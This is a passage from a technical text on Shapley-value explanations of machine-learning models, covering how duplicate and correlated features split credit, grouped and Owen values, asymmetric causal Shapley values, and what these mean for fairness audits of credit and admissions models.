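Supporters of the marginal version reply that if the model uses only B, the marginal shares are 20 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. Adding the duplicate column doesn't change the shares of A and B, and nobody has to decide whether C is a separate player.

This answer depends on the model using only B. Many other models give the same prediction whenever B and C are equal, but their marginal shares can be very different. In the table, "the B model" is the original credit model, and "the C model" is the same formula with C in place of B.

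| Model | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The B model | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| The C model | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| The average of the B and C models | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 times the B model minus 0.5 times the C model | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| The B model, plus 240 points if A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 | 30 | 80 | −50 |

All five models give this applicant a score of 60, and their scores match for every applicant who could exist. In the conditional version, all five models have shares of 23.3, 18.3 and 18.3.

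In the first four models, A's marginal share stays at 20 and only the division between B and C changes. In the last model, A's share changes too. No real applicant has B = 1 and C = 0, but the marginal version creates this combination when it takes the value of C from another applicant.

The training algorithm determines which copy a model uses. Mohseni and colleagues tested this on EMBER-2018, a public data set of features extracted from Windows programs. They added exact copies of existing features and trained models with LightGBM and XGBoost, two methods that build models from decision trees.

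For LightGBM, with 20 features and one copy of each, the original features' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from equal division. With up to 100 copies per group of features, the average loss was still only 44.6 per cent, although exact conditional values would have given the originals almost nothing. The authors explain that LightGBM used few of the extra copies. Results for XGBoost were less regular, with some groups of original features losing more than 80 per cent of their attribution and others sometimes gaining. The average loss was 37.9 per cent and the median 28.9 per cent.

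The authors say that the detectors were fixed and only the explanation changed. But they attribute the results to how the algorithms chose among copies when building the trees, which means the copies must have been present during training. The models therefore probably changed, even though their accuracy didn't. If so, the experiment is better evidence that training can divide a feature's role among its copies than that conditional values follow the 1/m rule.

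### Two fairness audits of the same model

Kumar and colleagues apply their example to discrimination, with B as a sensitive feature and C as a non-sensitive feature that matches it perfectly. They point out that two fairness audits of the same function would give different numbers. For example, B could record whether an applicant belongs to a protected group, and C which of two neighbourhoods the applicant lives in, with all members of the group living in one and everyone else in the other.

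Suppose both auditors use conditional values to examine the same model and the applicant who scored 60. The first lists A and B as players and reports that group membership accounts for 40 points, or two thirds of the score. The second lists all three features and reports 18.3 points, or less than a third. Neither has made an arithmetic error. If a rule flagged any sensitive feature with more than half of the score, only the first auditor would flag group membership.

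A lender could exploit this by recording more proxies. If nine columns contained the same information, group membership would receive only 3.6 points. A lender could also record extra proxies by accident, because application forms often ask for closely related facts.

Marginal values give group membership 40 points if the model uses B, none if it uses C, and 20 if it averages the two, although each applicant is treated the same in all three cases. A lender who wanted a clean audit could therefore train the model on neighbourhood alone, as in the redlining example. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* criticises marginal values because they can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features.

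A lender could even hide direct use of B. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes 2020 work on models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. The researchers reduced the sensitive features' Shapley shares to zero by changing how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs.

The two auditors using conditional values would still agree on v. Learning the applicant's group raises the expected score by 30 points if nothing else is known, and by 50 points if A is known. Listing C as a player changes neither number. To agree on a single share for group membership, the auditors would also need a rule for B and C. Counting them as one player would give the pair 40 points, the same as B's share on the shorter list. Always placing B before C would not give B the same 40 points, because B would average 36.7 points over the three remaining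 orderings.

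## Merging dependent features into one player

Merging group membership and its perfect proxy into one player would settle the two auditors' disagreement. This would require no causal knowledge, because the auditors can tell from the data alone that the two columns carry the same information.

An analyst can merge dependent features by dropping the redundant feature, reporting one share for the whole group, or keeping a share for each feature but making the members of a group enter the coalition together.

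### Dropping, grouping and entering together

Dropping a duplicate feature works well when the copy is exact. In the credit model where C repeats B, removing C restores the two-player shares of 20 points for A and 40 for B. With an inexact copy, it matters which column the analyst drops. Suppose the model uses A and B, C matches B for nine applicants in ten, and the analyst drops B. For an applicant with A = B = C = 1, knowing A and C gives an expected score of only 50. The conditional shares are then 18 for A and 32 for C, which leaves 10 of the 60 points unexplained.

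In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) keep every feature but compute one share per group. They use groups instead of features as the players in the Shapley formula and leave v unchanged, so the value of a set of groups is the expected prediction when all the features in those groups are known. With the groups {A} and {B, C}, the calculation is the same as in the two-player game, so A receives 20 points and the pair receives 40.

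Having fewer players also makes the calculation much faster. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. The method is part of the R package shapr. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe the package as focused on conditional values and say that almost all the others they surveyed estimate only marginal ones.

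The Owen value, published by Guillermo Owen in 1977, gives each feature its own share. It averages a feature's contribution only over orderings that keep each group's members together. If B and C form a group, it uses four of the six orderings of A, B and C.

| Ordering | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
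| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The general formula multiplies two Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order within the group:

Owen value of i = Σ over R, Σ over T of [r!(m − r − 1)!/m!] × [t!(s − t − 1)!/s!] × [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)]

Here m is the number of groups and s is the number of features in i's group. R is any set of r other groups, Q is the set of all features in those groups, and T is any set of t other features from i's own group. For B, both weights are always 1/2, so its share is (30 + 0 + 50 + 0)/4 = 20.

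If C matches B for only nine applicants in ten, the Owen values are 20 for A, 24 for B and 16 for C. B and C still total 40, but B's value is larger because the model uses B and not C.

The SHAP library's partition explainer uses the Owen value. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) say in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that modern SHAP implementations include the Owen value because features such as neighbouring pixels are rarely independent.

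### Why the pair now receives 40 points

The Owen value leaves out the orderings B, A, C and C, A, B. In both, A arrives between the two copies and adds 30 points, which is why its ordinary Shapley value rose from 20 to 23.3. When B and C enter together, A comes first in half of the orderings, as it did without C, and the coalitions it can join have the same values as in the two-player game.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, call the game played between groups the *quotient game*. A method has the *quotient game property* if the shares of a group's members add up to what the group would receive as a single player. The Owen value has this property, but ordinary Shapley values don't. With Shapley values, B's and C's shares add up to 36.7 points when they are separate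 players, but they receive 40 as one player.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains the property by calculating the Owen value in two steps. The first step finds, for each subset of a group's members, the Shapley value that the group would receive if it contained only those members. In the game with A, the group would receive 40 points whether it contained B, C, or both. The second step divides the 40 points between B and C by the ordinary Shapley formula, which gives each 20. Efficiency in the second step guarantees that the members' shares add up to the group's.

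### Group shares compared with summed shares

An analyst who already has individual Shapley values might prefer to add them up within each group. Jullum and his co-authors prove that this gives the same result as their method if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of one another. The groups in the credit example are independent, but the model is not such a sum because 20 of the 60 points require both A and B. The lender's model that uses only salary is such a sum, but its groups are dependent. Entering salary twice lowered education's conditional share from 0.8 to 0.53, and merging the two salary columns restores it to 0.8.

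They also ran simulations to measure how much the two methods differ. They drew ten normally distributed features with correlations from 0 to 0.9 and divided them into either three groups or five pairs. They computed both kinds of share for 100 cases, using linear models and models built from cosines, some with added interactions. The differences generally grew with the correlation and were larger with three groups than with five pairs. But the differences stayed small when the features within each group had a correlation of 0.87 and the groups were only weakly correlated with one another.

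The cosine model with interactions between groups showed large differences even when all ten features were independent, which is hard to explain. Each interaction involved only two features, and when features are independent, both methods split such an interaction equally between the two groups. The differences should therefore have been zero. The researchers estimated each expected prediction from 1,000 random draws, so estimation error may explain some of the differences.

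In their real-data example, a random forest trained on 10,302 records predicts car-insurance claims from 23 features. They grouped the features into personal information, track record and car information. One driver was a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims. His personal information lowered his predicted risk, while his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it. These explanations are easy to read, but the example can't show that the explanations are accurate, because nobody knows the correct shares for a real driver.

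### Groups formed by mutual information

The insurance groups were based on the features' meanings. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead group features by their dependence, which they measure with the *maximal information coefficient*. To calculate it, one lays a grid over the scatter plot of two variables and measures how much knowing a point's column reduces uncertainty about its row. Dividing this by the largest reduction possible for a grid of that size gives a score between 0 and 1, and the coefficient is the highest score over all possible grids. It is zero only if the variables are independent.

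The distance between two features is one minus the coefficient. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, producing a tree. Miroshnikov and colleagues define the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members. Cutting the tree at a chosen distance gives the final groups.

They tested this on seven simulated variables. The first four were a number x and noisy versions of x², sin(x) and x/2. The fifth was unrelated to the others, and the last two were the coordinates of points on a noisy circle. Cutting the tree at a distance of 0.7 recovered these three groups. Clustering by ordinary correlation with the same cut-off joined only x and x/2. Correlation can miss curved relationships. If x is spread evenly around zero, for example, it has no correlation with its square, even though it determines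 the square completely. The test supports using a measure that detects such relationships, but it is weak evidence for the cut-off of 0.7, because the researchers knew the right groups in advance.

Their main theoretical results concern *stability*, meaning that two models with similar predictions on real data should have similar explanations. They prove that conditional Shapley values are stable. The overall root-mean-square difference between two models' shares can't exceed the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. Marginal values have no such limit when two features depend on each other strongly enough. The last model in the earlier table of marginal shares added 240 points when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, which never happens in real data. If it added 2,400 points instead, the marginal shares of A, B and C would be 120, 440 and −500, although no real applicant's score would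 change.

If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional group shares are equal, so the marginal shares become stable too. In all five models in that table, A receives 20 points and the pair receives 40, however large the bonus, because the group method fills in B and C from the same person and so never creates an applicant with B = 1 and C = 0. The marginal Owen values for B and C also add up to 40, but the split between them can still be extreme. With the 240-point bonus, B receives 85 and C receives −45.

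An experiment shows the same effect in trained models. The data had three features. The first two were noisy functions of the same hidden number, and the third was independent. The outcome was three times the product of the second and third features, plus a little noise. The researchers trained one model with XGBoost and another with gradient boosting (GBM) on the same 25,000 cases, then compared marginal explanations for 1,000 of them. The XGBoost model barely used the first feature, while the GBM model used it heavily.

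| Quantity compared | Typical difference between the two models |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.09 |
| Share of feature 1 | 0.181 |
| Share of feature 2 | 0.186 |
| Share of feature 3 | 0.051 |
| Share of features 1 and 2 as one group | 0.052 |

Merging the first two features therefore reduced the disagreement about them by more than two thirds. The paper lists a difference of 0.49 for feature 3 after the merger, but that would exceed the paper's proven limit, so it is presumably a misprint for 0.049. The experiment used only three features, and the researchers knew which two belonged together.

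Groups of features in real data are rarely independent of each other. In the lender's data, education is still correlated with the two salary columns after they are merged, and the marginal and conditional versions still give education different shares. Adding education to the group would remove this difference, but it would leave a single player that receives the whole score. Miroshnikov and colleagues aim for weakly independent groups, for which the two versions give approximately equal values.

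### Where one group ends and another begins

Exact copies belong together, but most dependence is partial, so the analyst must choose a threshold. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a maximal information coefficient of 0.3. Verdinelli and Wasserman use a different rule for LOCO, which measures how much accuracy falls without a feature. Before removing a feature, they remove every other feature whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold, so that a near-copy doesn't make it look unimportant. They set the threshold at 0.5 in their examples and call this solution "somewhat ad-hoc". Whatever the threshold, a feature can fall above it in one sample and below it in another from the same population.

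The size of the change varies. For the nine-in-ten copy of B, A's share is 22.7 points if B and C are separate and 20 if they are merged. In the lender's data, education and salary have a correlation of 0.8. For an applicant with high education and an average salary, the two features have separate conditional shares of 0.8 and −0.8. Merging them gives a single share of zero, which hides that they moved the expected score in opposite directions.

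Another difficulty is that two features can each be correlated with a third without being correlated with each other. Suppose household income is the sum of the applicant's income and a partner's income, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Household income then has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them, so it should be grouped with both, but that would put two uncorrelated features in the same group.

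The result depends on how the clustering method measures the distance between groups. If it uses the closest pair of members, it can merge all three incomes. If it uses the most distant pair, it joins household income to only one of the others, and small chance variations in the sample determine which.

Suppose the score equals household income and both individual incomes are one unit above average, so the score is 2. If household income is merged with the applicant's income, the pair receives 1.5 and the partner's income receives 0.5. If it is merged with the partner's income, the applicant's income receives 0.5. Merging treats the two individual incomes differently even though they play identical roles. In this example, the Owen value avoids the problem by giving household income 1 and each individual income 0.5 under either grouping.

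The Owen value is not always so robust. Grouping A with C and leaving B by itself gives Owen values of 25 for A, 15 for B and 20 for C. B and C then receive different shares even though they add the same amount to every coalition. The Owen value preserves symmetry among the members of a group and between whole groups, but not between features in different groups.

### What a group share can hide

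The pair {B, C} receives 40 points whether the model uses B, C or both, so the group share is stable. But an engineer can't use that share to find out whether a broken feed for column C will affect the scores. Marginal Owen values can be used for this, because they give all 40 points to one column if the model uses only that column.

Jullum and his co-authors accept that grouping may "disguise single feature contributions of interest", but argue that the benefits far outweigh this risk when there are many features. That seems right for an overview, though some readers need to know about individual features. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover, point out that American law requires lenders to notify applicants of adverse decisions, such as a refusal of credit. The lender must therefore be able to explain which attributes contributed, and a group of ten may be too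 vague for this.

Merging features can help a fairness audit. Group membership and neighbourhood, merged into one player, would receive 40 points however many other proxies the lender recorded, as long as the auditor recognised those proxies and added them to the player. The 40 points wouldn't show whether the model used group membership directly, but an auditor testing for demographic parity doesn't need to know that.

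Grouping can also defeat an audit. If the lender groups neighbourhood with A and leaves group membership by itself, group membership receives only 15 points, down from 18.3 when all three features are separate. A label such as "location and finances" could make this grouping look natural. The car-insurance example has a milder version of the problem. Its personal-information group combines gender with income and distance to work, so the group's share can't show how much gender contributed. An auditor would therefore need to choose the groups, or at least approve them before seeing any shares.

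### Reporting at several levels

One reply to these objections is to report several groupings. Jullum and his co-authors say there is no gold standard for groups and suggest explaining the same prediction with more than one. Miroshnikov and colleagues make such reports consistent by extending the two-step calculation to the whole clustering tree. The calculation divides each branch's share among the branches below it, so the shares at every level add up to the same total. In the credit example, the top level has 60 points, the next has 20 for A and 40 for the pair, and the lowest has 20 for each feature. A reader can see the total for the duplicates as well as the individual shares, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a single threshold. But the tree can still be wrong. For example, it would have to join household income to one person's income before the other's.

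Zhou and colleagues study how to choose the tree, mainly for images. They write that the Owen value's success "critically depends on how feature groups are defined". They show that two common ways of dividing an image, into rectangular blocks or into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, violate consistency properties they consider important. Their alternative aims to keep groups meaningful at every level of the tree. In their tests on images and tabular data, it was faster and more accurate than the standard SHAP methods they compared it with.

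Other recent work takes the groups from the structure of the data, so it needs no threshold. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* puts all the features of one event in the same group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such methods, recommends the Owen value when several signals belong to the same "evidence channel" and uses fraud detection as an example. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* treats genetic measurements as a group and gives the groups a causal order.

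A structural grouping is easiest to justify when the columns began as one feature. Many models can't read a category such as a job title, so programmers replace it with a yes-or-no column for each possible title. Jullum et al. suggest merging these columns again for the explanation, because readers want a single share for the original feature. Grouping by source is less reliable because it can separate duplicates. If annual salary comes from an application form and monthly salary from bank records, they end up in different groups, and each can again reduce the other's share.

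## Crediting the causal ancestor: census income and college admissions

Merging duplicate features determines how many points the pair receives, but not how to divide them. The Owen value gives B and its copy C 20 points each, because symmetry still applies within a group. If B is group membership and C is the matching neighbourhood, an auditor may want to attribute the difference in scores to group membership and treat neighbourhood as an intermediate step. Frye and colleagues designed asymmetric Shapley values for analysts who have this kind of causal knowledge about their data.

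### The argument against symmetry

Frye and colleagues first ask when the symmetry axiom makes a difference. For conditional values, it applies to two features only if they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever other features are already known. If neither carries any information, the nullity axiom already gives both a share of zero. Symmetry can also apply to two independent features that play the same role in the model, and then there is no reason to prefer either one. Frye and colleagues consider it more common for each feature to determine the other, as annual and monthly salary do.

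If one feature in such a pair is known to be the "deterministic causal ancestor" of the other, they write, "one might want to" give the ancestor all the credit and the descendant none. Later accounts are firmer. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) say in their survey, *Causal Machine Learning*, that it "makes sense" to give the ancestor everything. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, call a feature that determines another "intuitively more relevant for any model and prediction". That can't be right for every purpose. If a lender's model uses only the neighbourhood column, an engineer deciding which data feed to protect needs to know about neighbourhood, whatever caused it.

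The suggestion also assumes that one feature of the pair causes the other. Annual salary is the ancestor if an employer sets yearly pay and divides it by twelve, but the descendant if the employer sets monthly pay. Both would produce the same data, so we can't tell from the data which order is right. In many files neither column causes the other, because both record the same fact.

Frye and colleagues favour the ancestor because the explanation then has fewer non-zero shares and the credit goes to the feature the analyst considers more fundamental. One of the paper's five NeurIPS reviewers called this argument "a bit circular". The criticism seems fair. Symmetry divides credit equally between equally informative features, which is a fault only if the ancestor deserves more. Knowing that B causes C doesn't explain why B should get more credit.

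### Weighting the orderings

An asymmetric Shapley value allows any weights w(π) on the orderings, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1:

asymmetric share of i = Σ over all orderings π of w(π) × [v(players before i in π, together with i) − v(players before i in π)]

With unequal weights, the shares generally lose symmetry but keep efficiency, linearity and nullity. Another reviewer pointed out that game theorists had studied such shares for decades under the names "quasivalues" and "random-order values".

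Frye and colleagues also state that asymmetric values "uniquely satisfy" the three remaining axioms. The same reviewer reasonably asked for a proof or a citation, because the axioms also allow negative weights. In the credit game with only A and B, suppose the ordering A, B has a weight of 1.5 and the ordering B, A has a weight of −0.5. A would then receive 0 points and B 60, and all three axioms would still hold. Ruling out negative weights requires a further condition, such as that no player receives a negative share in a game where adding a player never lowers v.

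The weights encode causal knowledge. Under the *causes-first* rule, every ordering that puts each known ancestor before its known descendants gets the same weight, and all other orderings get zero. With no causal knowledge, every ordering qualifies and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Under an *effects-first* rule, an ancestor enters only after chosen descendants.

The lender's model that scores applicants on salary alone illustrates the two rules when the ancestor only partly determines the descendant. Education raises salary, with a correlation of 0.8, and the score is twice the salary, measured in standard deviations. The shares below use conditional values.

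| Education, salary | Ordinary shares (education, salary) | Causes-first | Effects-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.2 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0, 2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.8 | 1.6, −1.6 | 0, 0 |
| −1, 1 | −0.8, 2.8 | −1.6, 3.6 | 0, 2 |

For the applicant who is one standard deviation above average in both features, the causes-first rule gives education 1.6 of the 2 points. Salary gets the other 0.4, which is the part of the score that education doesn't predict. Education would receive all 2 points only if it determined salary exactly. The ordinary shares lie halfway between the shares under the two rules, because with two players each rule uses one of the two orderings.

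In this case, the effects-first shares equal the marginal ones. Marginal shares for this model are the same in either order, so the causes-first rule changes nothing unless the analyst uses conditional values. Only the conditional value function counts the information that features share, and the ordering then decides which feature gets credit for it. Frye and colleagues therefore insist on getting the correlations right before adding causal knowledge.

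### What happens to the other features

Kumar and colleagues present the method as a solution to the copied-feature problem. They write that under it a fully redundant feature gets no credit and "will not change the resulting value of the remaining features". In their example, if C is known to be a causal descendant of B, the asymmetric shares of A and B should be the same with or without C. They then criticise how much the method depends on prior causal knowledge.

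The credit game can test this. For the applicant with a score of 60, v(A) = 10, v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) = 30, and any coalition containing A and at least one of the copies is worth 60. The causes-first rule permits three of the six orderings:

| Ordering | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 |

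The first half of the claim is correct, since C receives nothing, but the second half is wrong. Without C, the shares were 20 for A and 40 for B, and adding the copy still moves 3.3 points from B to A, as it did in the ordinary Shapley value. The causal knowledge only moves C's 18.3 points to B.

A's share depends only on how often A comes before B. If p is the total weight of the orderings in which it does, then:

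share of A = p × v(A) + (1 − p) × [v(AB) − v(B)]

With two players, p is 1/2. If we add C and require B to come before C, three orderings are permitted. A comes before B in only one of them, so p falls to 1/3.

Whether Kumar and colleagues' claim is true therefore depends on the weights. The general definition allows any weights, and some make the claim true. But the text they quote from offers a guideline that gives all permitted orderings equal weight, and under that guideline the claim fails in this example. Frye and colleagues call the guideline "simple and natural", and Companeetz and colleagues also read the method as using equal weights.

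The claim does hold under certain extra assumptions. If B and C enter as a block, with B first, only the orders A, B, C and B, C, A remain, and the shares are 20, 40 and 0. This combines a causal order with the grouping used for the Owen value. The claim also holds if A and B don't interact, because A then adds the same amount wherever it enters, or if the analyst also knows whether A comes before or after B.

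The causes-first rule still does much better than the ordinary one when there are many proxies. If group membership B has eight exact copies, all declared to be its effects, B receives 32 points, compared with 3.6 under the ordinary rule. As more copies are added, B's credit falls towards 30 but never reaches it, so B always keeps more than half of the score. A lender could no longer hide group membership by recording more columns, provided the auditor recognised each one as an effect of group membership.

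### Census income

Frye and colleagues tested the causes-first rule on the Census Income data set, which covers about 49,000 people from United States population surveys of 1994 and 1995. Each record has 13 features and shows whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their neural network predicted this correctly for about 85 per cent of people. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 76 per cent.

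They treated age, sex, native country and race as ancestors because birth determines them. The other eight features had to come later: marital status, education, relationship, occupation, capital gain, capital loss, hours per week and work class. They left the order within each group open. This permits one in 495 orderings and reduces the number of coalitions from 4,096 to 271.

The experiment explains accuracy over the whole data set rather than one person's prediction. Here v(S) is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct answer given only the features in S, whereas accuracy usually means how often the more probable answer is correct. Giving everyone the average prediction would make v(S) about 64 per cent, because 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64.

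The paper compares three explanations of the same network. In the marginal explanation, marital status mattered more than relationship, which suggests that the network relied on it more directly. In the ordinary conditional explanation, the two had equal values because they are so closely correlated. In the asymmetric explanation, sex had the largest value, although its ordinary conditional value was relatively small. Sex accounted for roughly 3 percentage points of accuracy. Of the network's 85 points, probably only about 20 are divided among the features.

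The relationship column helps explain the change, because one of its values, "husband", reveals the person's sex. In the ordinary average, sex often enters after relationship and then has little left to add. When sex enters before all eight later features, it gets credit for whatever it predicts about them. The paper lists marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours as the most visible examples.

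A feature whose main role is to interact with later features can lose credit by going first. They also say that placing a feature among the ancestors gives it a share at least as large as its ordinary conditional value, which is therefore not true in general. In the credit game, measured by variance explained across the four types of applicant, A explains 100 on its own and adds 500 after B, so its ordinary share is 300. Placing it first would lower that to 100.

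The 3 points measure how much sex reveals about the network's output, not how much the network uses it. Sex could receive a similar value in a network that never received the sex column but relied on relationship and marital status, just as education receives credit in the lender's model. The figure also doesn't explain why sex is informative. Discrimination by employers, different choices of occupation and the way the survey recorded households could all contribute.

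The causal knowledge used in this experiment is easy to defend, because a person's job can't change their age or country of birth. Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage that such crude knowledge is enough. Jullum and colleagues' current software package, shapr, similarly lets the user group the features and set a causal order between the groups, without ordering the features within each group.

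A more detailed causal graph permits fewer orderings but can make the calculation harder to organise. Companeetz and colleagues adapted a standard medical test network called Child and found about 741 billion permitted orderings. As in the usual Shapley formula, they grouped orderings that put the same features ahead of a given one. This left about 2,000 cases per feature, which their algorithm listed in less than a second. The exact method works only on tree-shaped graphs, so for other graphs they draw permitted orderings at random. In the Child network, 1,000 random orderings gave an average relative error of around 8 per cent.

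They also warn against using the same graph for the probabilities and the causal order, although their experiments do so. The algorithm needs a graph for each, and a graph can describe the probabilities correctly even if some of its arrows point against the direction of causation. An analyst who takes such a graph from the data and uses it for the causal order may credit an effect as if it were an ancestor.

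### College admissions

The second experiment is about discrimination and reverses the order. Frye and colleagues created two artificial data sets inspired by a controversy over admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Each applicant has a gender, a test score and a choice of department, and is either admitted or rejected.

In the first data set, called "fair", the university admits 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, only because more women apply to the more competitive department. In the "unfair" data set, unrecorded referrals also affect admission, and men refer other men more often than they refer women. The admission rates are still similar, at 64 per cent for men and 36 per cent for women.

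The printed formula for admission appears to give the effect of department the wrong sign, since it conflicts with this description. Reversing the sign reproduces the rates of 62 and 38 per cent in the fair data. In the unfair data it gives about 66 and 34 per cent, which differ slightly from the published rates.

A neural network was trained on each data set, and both reached about 73 per cent accuracy. The Shapley calculation used only orderings in which department comes before gender, weighted equally, and the test score could enter anywhere. Gender received 0.0002 in the fair data and 0.0105 in the unfair data, each with an uncertainty of 0.0001. The units are again average probability given to the correct answer, so 0.0105 is about one percentage point.

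In a simpler example without test scores, half of the applicants are men, and one department admits 80 per cent of its applicants while the other admits 20 per cent. If 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women apply to the first department, the overall admission rates are again 62 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women. In the unfair version, each department's overall rate stays the same, but its rate for men is ten points higher than its rate for women. The first department admits 83 per cent of men and 73 per cent of women, and the second admits 27 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women. The table gives explanations of the predictions for applicants to the first department, in percentage points above the average of 50.

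| Applicant | Prediction above average | Gender first (gender, department) | Department first (gender, department) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, fair data | 30 | 12, 18 | 0, 30 |
| Woman, fair data | 30 | −12, 42 | 0, 30 |
| Man, unfair data | 33 | 16.2, 16.8 | 3, 30 |
| Woman, unfair data | 23 | −16.2, 39.2 | −7, 30 |

When department enters first, it gets all the credit for the difference in where men and women apply. Gender gets only what it adds within a department, which is zero in the fair data. Under the causes-first order used in the census experiment, gender would enter first and get a large share of the credit in both data sets, so the rule wouldn't separate them well. With the published admission rates, being a man would be worth 12 points in the fair data and 14 in the unfair data.

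The published value of 0.0105 is on a scale that makes gaps look small. In the simpler example, the ten-point gap within each department gives gender an overall value of only 0.0042, and doubling the gap would quadruple that value. Reading 0.0105 as a one-percentage-point change in the chance of admission would badly underestimate the effect of gender.

Another reviewer asked whether existing methods could also tell the two models apart. Frye and colleagues reply in the paper that ordinary Shapley values are generally non-zero for all three features in both cases. This is true of conditional values, but marginal values could distinguish the models. In the simpler example, a model that has learned the fair admission rates doesn't need gender once it has department, so gender's marginal share can be zero. In the unfair version, gender's marginal share is 5 points for a man in the first department.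 The experiment therefore doesn't show that the new method is necessary.

The new method has the advantage that it can still credit gender when a model discriminates through a proxy. Suppose the application form also asks for a title, such as Mr or Ms, and the model uses the title instead of gender. Gender's marginal share is then zero even in the unfair data. With department first, then gender, then title, gender still gets a share of 3 points for the man in the first department.

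But the published rule requires only that department come before gender, not that gender come before title. Gender comes before title in just one of the three orderings this allows, so the man's share for gender falls from 3 points to 1. A second exact proxy would reduce it to 0.5. This is the dilution problem again, and equal weights make it worse than in an ordinary Shapley value, where one copy halves the credit for what two features share. Declaring title an effect of gender restores the 3 points, so an auditor would need to combine the two rules and identify the proxies.

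### Who decides what excuses a disparity

Department goes first in this experiment because the authors consider the choice of department a legitimate reason for admission rates to differ. They call such a feature a *resolving variable*, a term from earlier work on causal fairness, and define it as a feature that the sensitive attribute influences in a way considered fair. A driver's collision history is another of their examples. The value left for gender then measures *unresolved discrimination*, the differences that no resolving variable accounts for.

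Frye and colleagues present it as a benefit that an organisation needs only a list of sensitive attributes and a list of resolving variables, not a causal graph. This makes the test easy to state in a policy, but the organisation must make the main decision, which variables go on each list, outside the calculation. They say this choice depends on context and could be a matter of law, company policy or a team's "moral compass".

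The same numbers can support opposite conclusions about discrimination, depending on the order of the features. In the credit example, group membership B receives 36.7 points if it comes before neighbourhood C, and zero if neighbourhood comes first. A lender who declares neighbourhood a resolving variable can therefore report no unresolved discrimination for a redlining model. The calculation can't show whether that choice is justified, because it treats neighbourhood exactly as it treats department choice. Even department choice is debatable as a resolving variable if a university discourages women from applying to some departments.

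One reviewer called this a "hidden" definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if other recorded features account for the whole relation between gender and admission. That goes slightly too far, since only features on the list can justify a difference. But a zero for gender is hard to interpret without the list. For lending, a list written by a regulator or an independent auditor would be more credible than one written by the lender.

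The value measures how much gender improves the prediction after the resolving variables are known, which the authors note is not the direct causal effect of gender on admission. In the unfair data, referrals are not an input to the network, and the value shows only that gender carries information that department doesn't. The authors know that referrals are responsible because they generated the data, but an auditor with real data would have to look for the cause.

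### What the reviewers objected to

Frye and colleagues' paper "generated a heated discussion", according to its meta-review. Several reviewers liked the idea, and one compared it favourably with papers that only report a better score on a standard benchmark. The main objections were about what the method explains and why causal knowledge should take the form of an ordering.

One reviewer described a model that fails to learn that A causes B and treats A and B equally. The asymmetric method would still give A more credit, which looks like a wrong explanation of the model. The authors' response clarified what the method explains to the reviewer's satisfaction, but not why its explanations are better. The objection is decisive for anyone who wants to know which columns the model uses. It is weaker against the claim that A, when it is known first, predicts most of the model's output, because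 that can be true whatever the model has learned about causes.

Even after the response, another reviewer was troubled that sex comes first in the census data but gender comes last in the admissions data, and said readers "don't know when or why to use either approach". The experiments suggest an answer. Causes-first shows how much of the output the ancestor predicts before its descendants are known, including everything it predicts through them. Effects-first shows how much the ancestor adds after the features that the analyst has chosen to hold fixed. Both are reasonable things to measure, but the causal order justifies only the first, while the second depends on a judgement about fairness.

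The same difficulty appears in a third experiment, which explained a network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings. The authors entered the 178 time steps in order, and the asymmetric values fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary values varied far less. The authors acknowledge that any other stretch of 25 steps would be just as informative. The early steps get the credit because they enter first, and a reviewer who understood this still couldn't see how it improved the explanation. Such an explanation would suit someone asking how soon a monitor could raise an alarm, but not a doctor looking for the part of the recording that contains the seizure.

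Kaddour and colleagues begin their chapter on explanations with a bank that cares mainly about income, and an applicant whose education and occupation are correlated with it. They say a causal explanation would help the applicant focus on raising their income instead of considering a change of career. The causes-first rule could do the opposite, because if education influences income, the rule moves credit from income to education, as it did in the lender's model, where salary kept only 0.4 of 2 points. The choice of rule again depends on the question, and the marginal shares would be more useful to an applicant who wanted to know what the bank looks at.

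Kaddour and colleagues also report a reply from Heskes and co-authors, who see "no need to resort to asymmetric Shapley values to incorporate causal knowledge". They instead use the causal value function, which lets them keep all orderings equally likely.

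## Asking what an intervention would change: bike rentals

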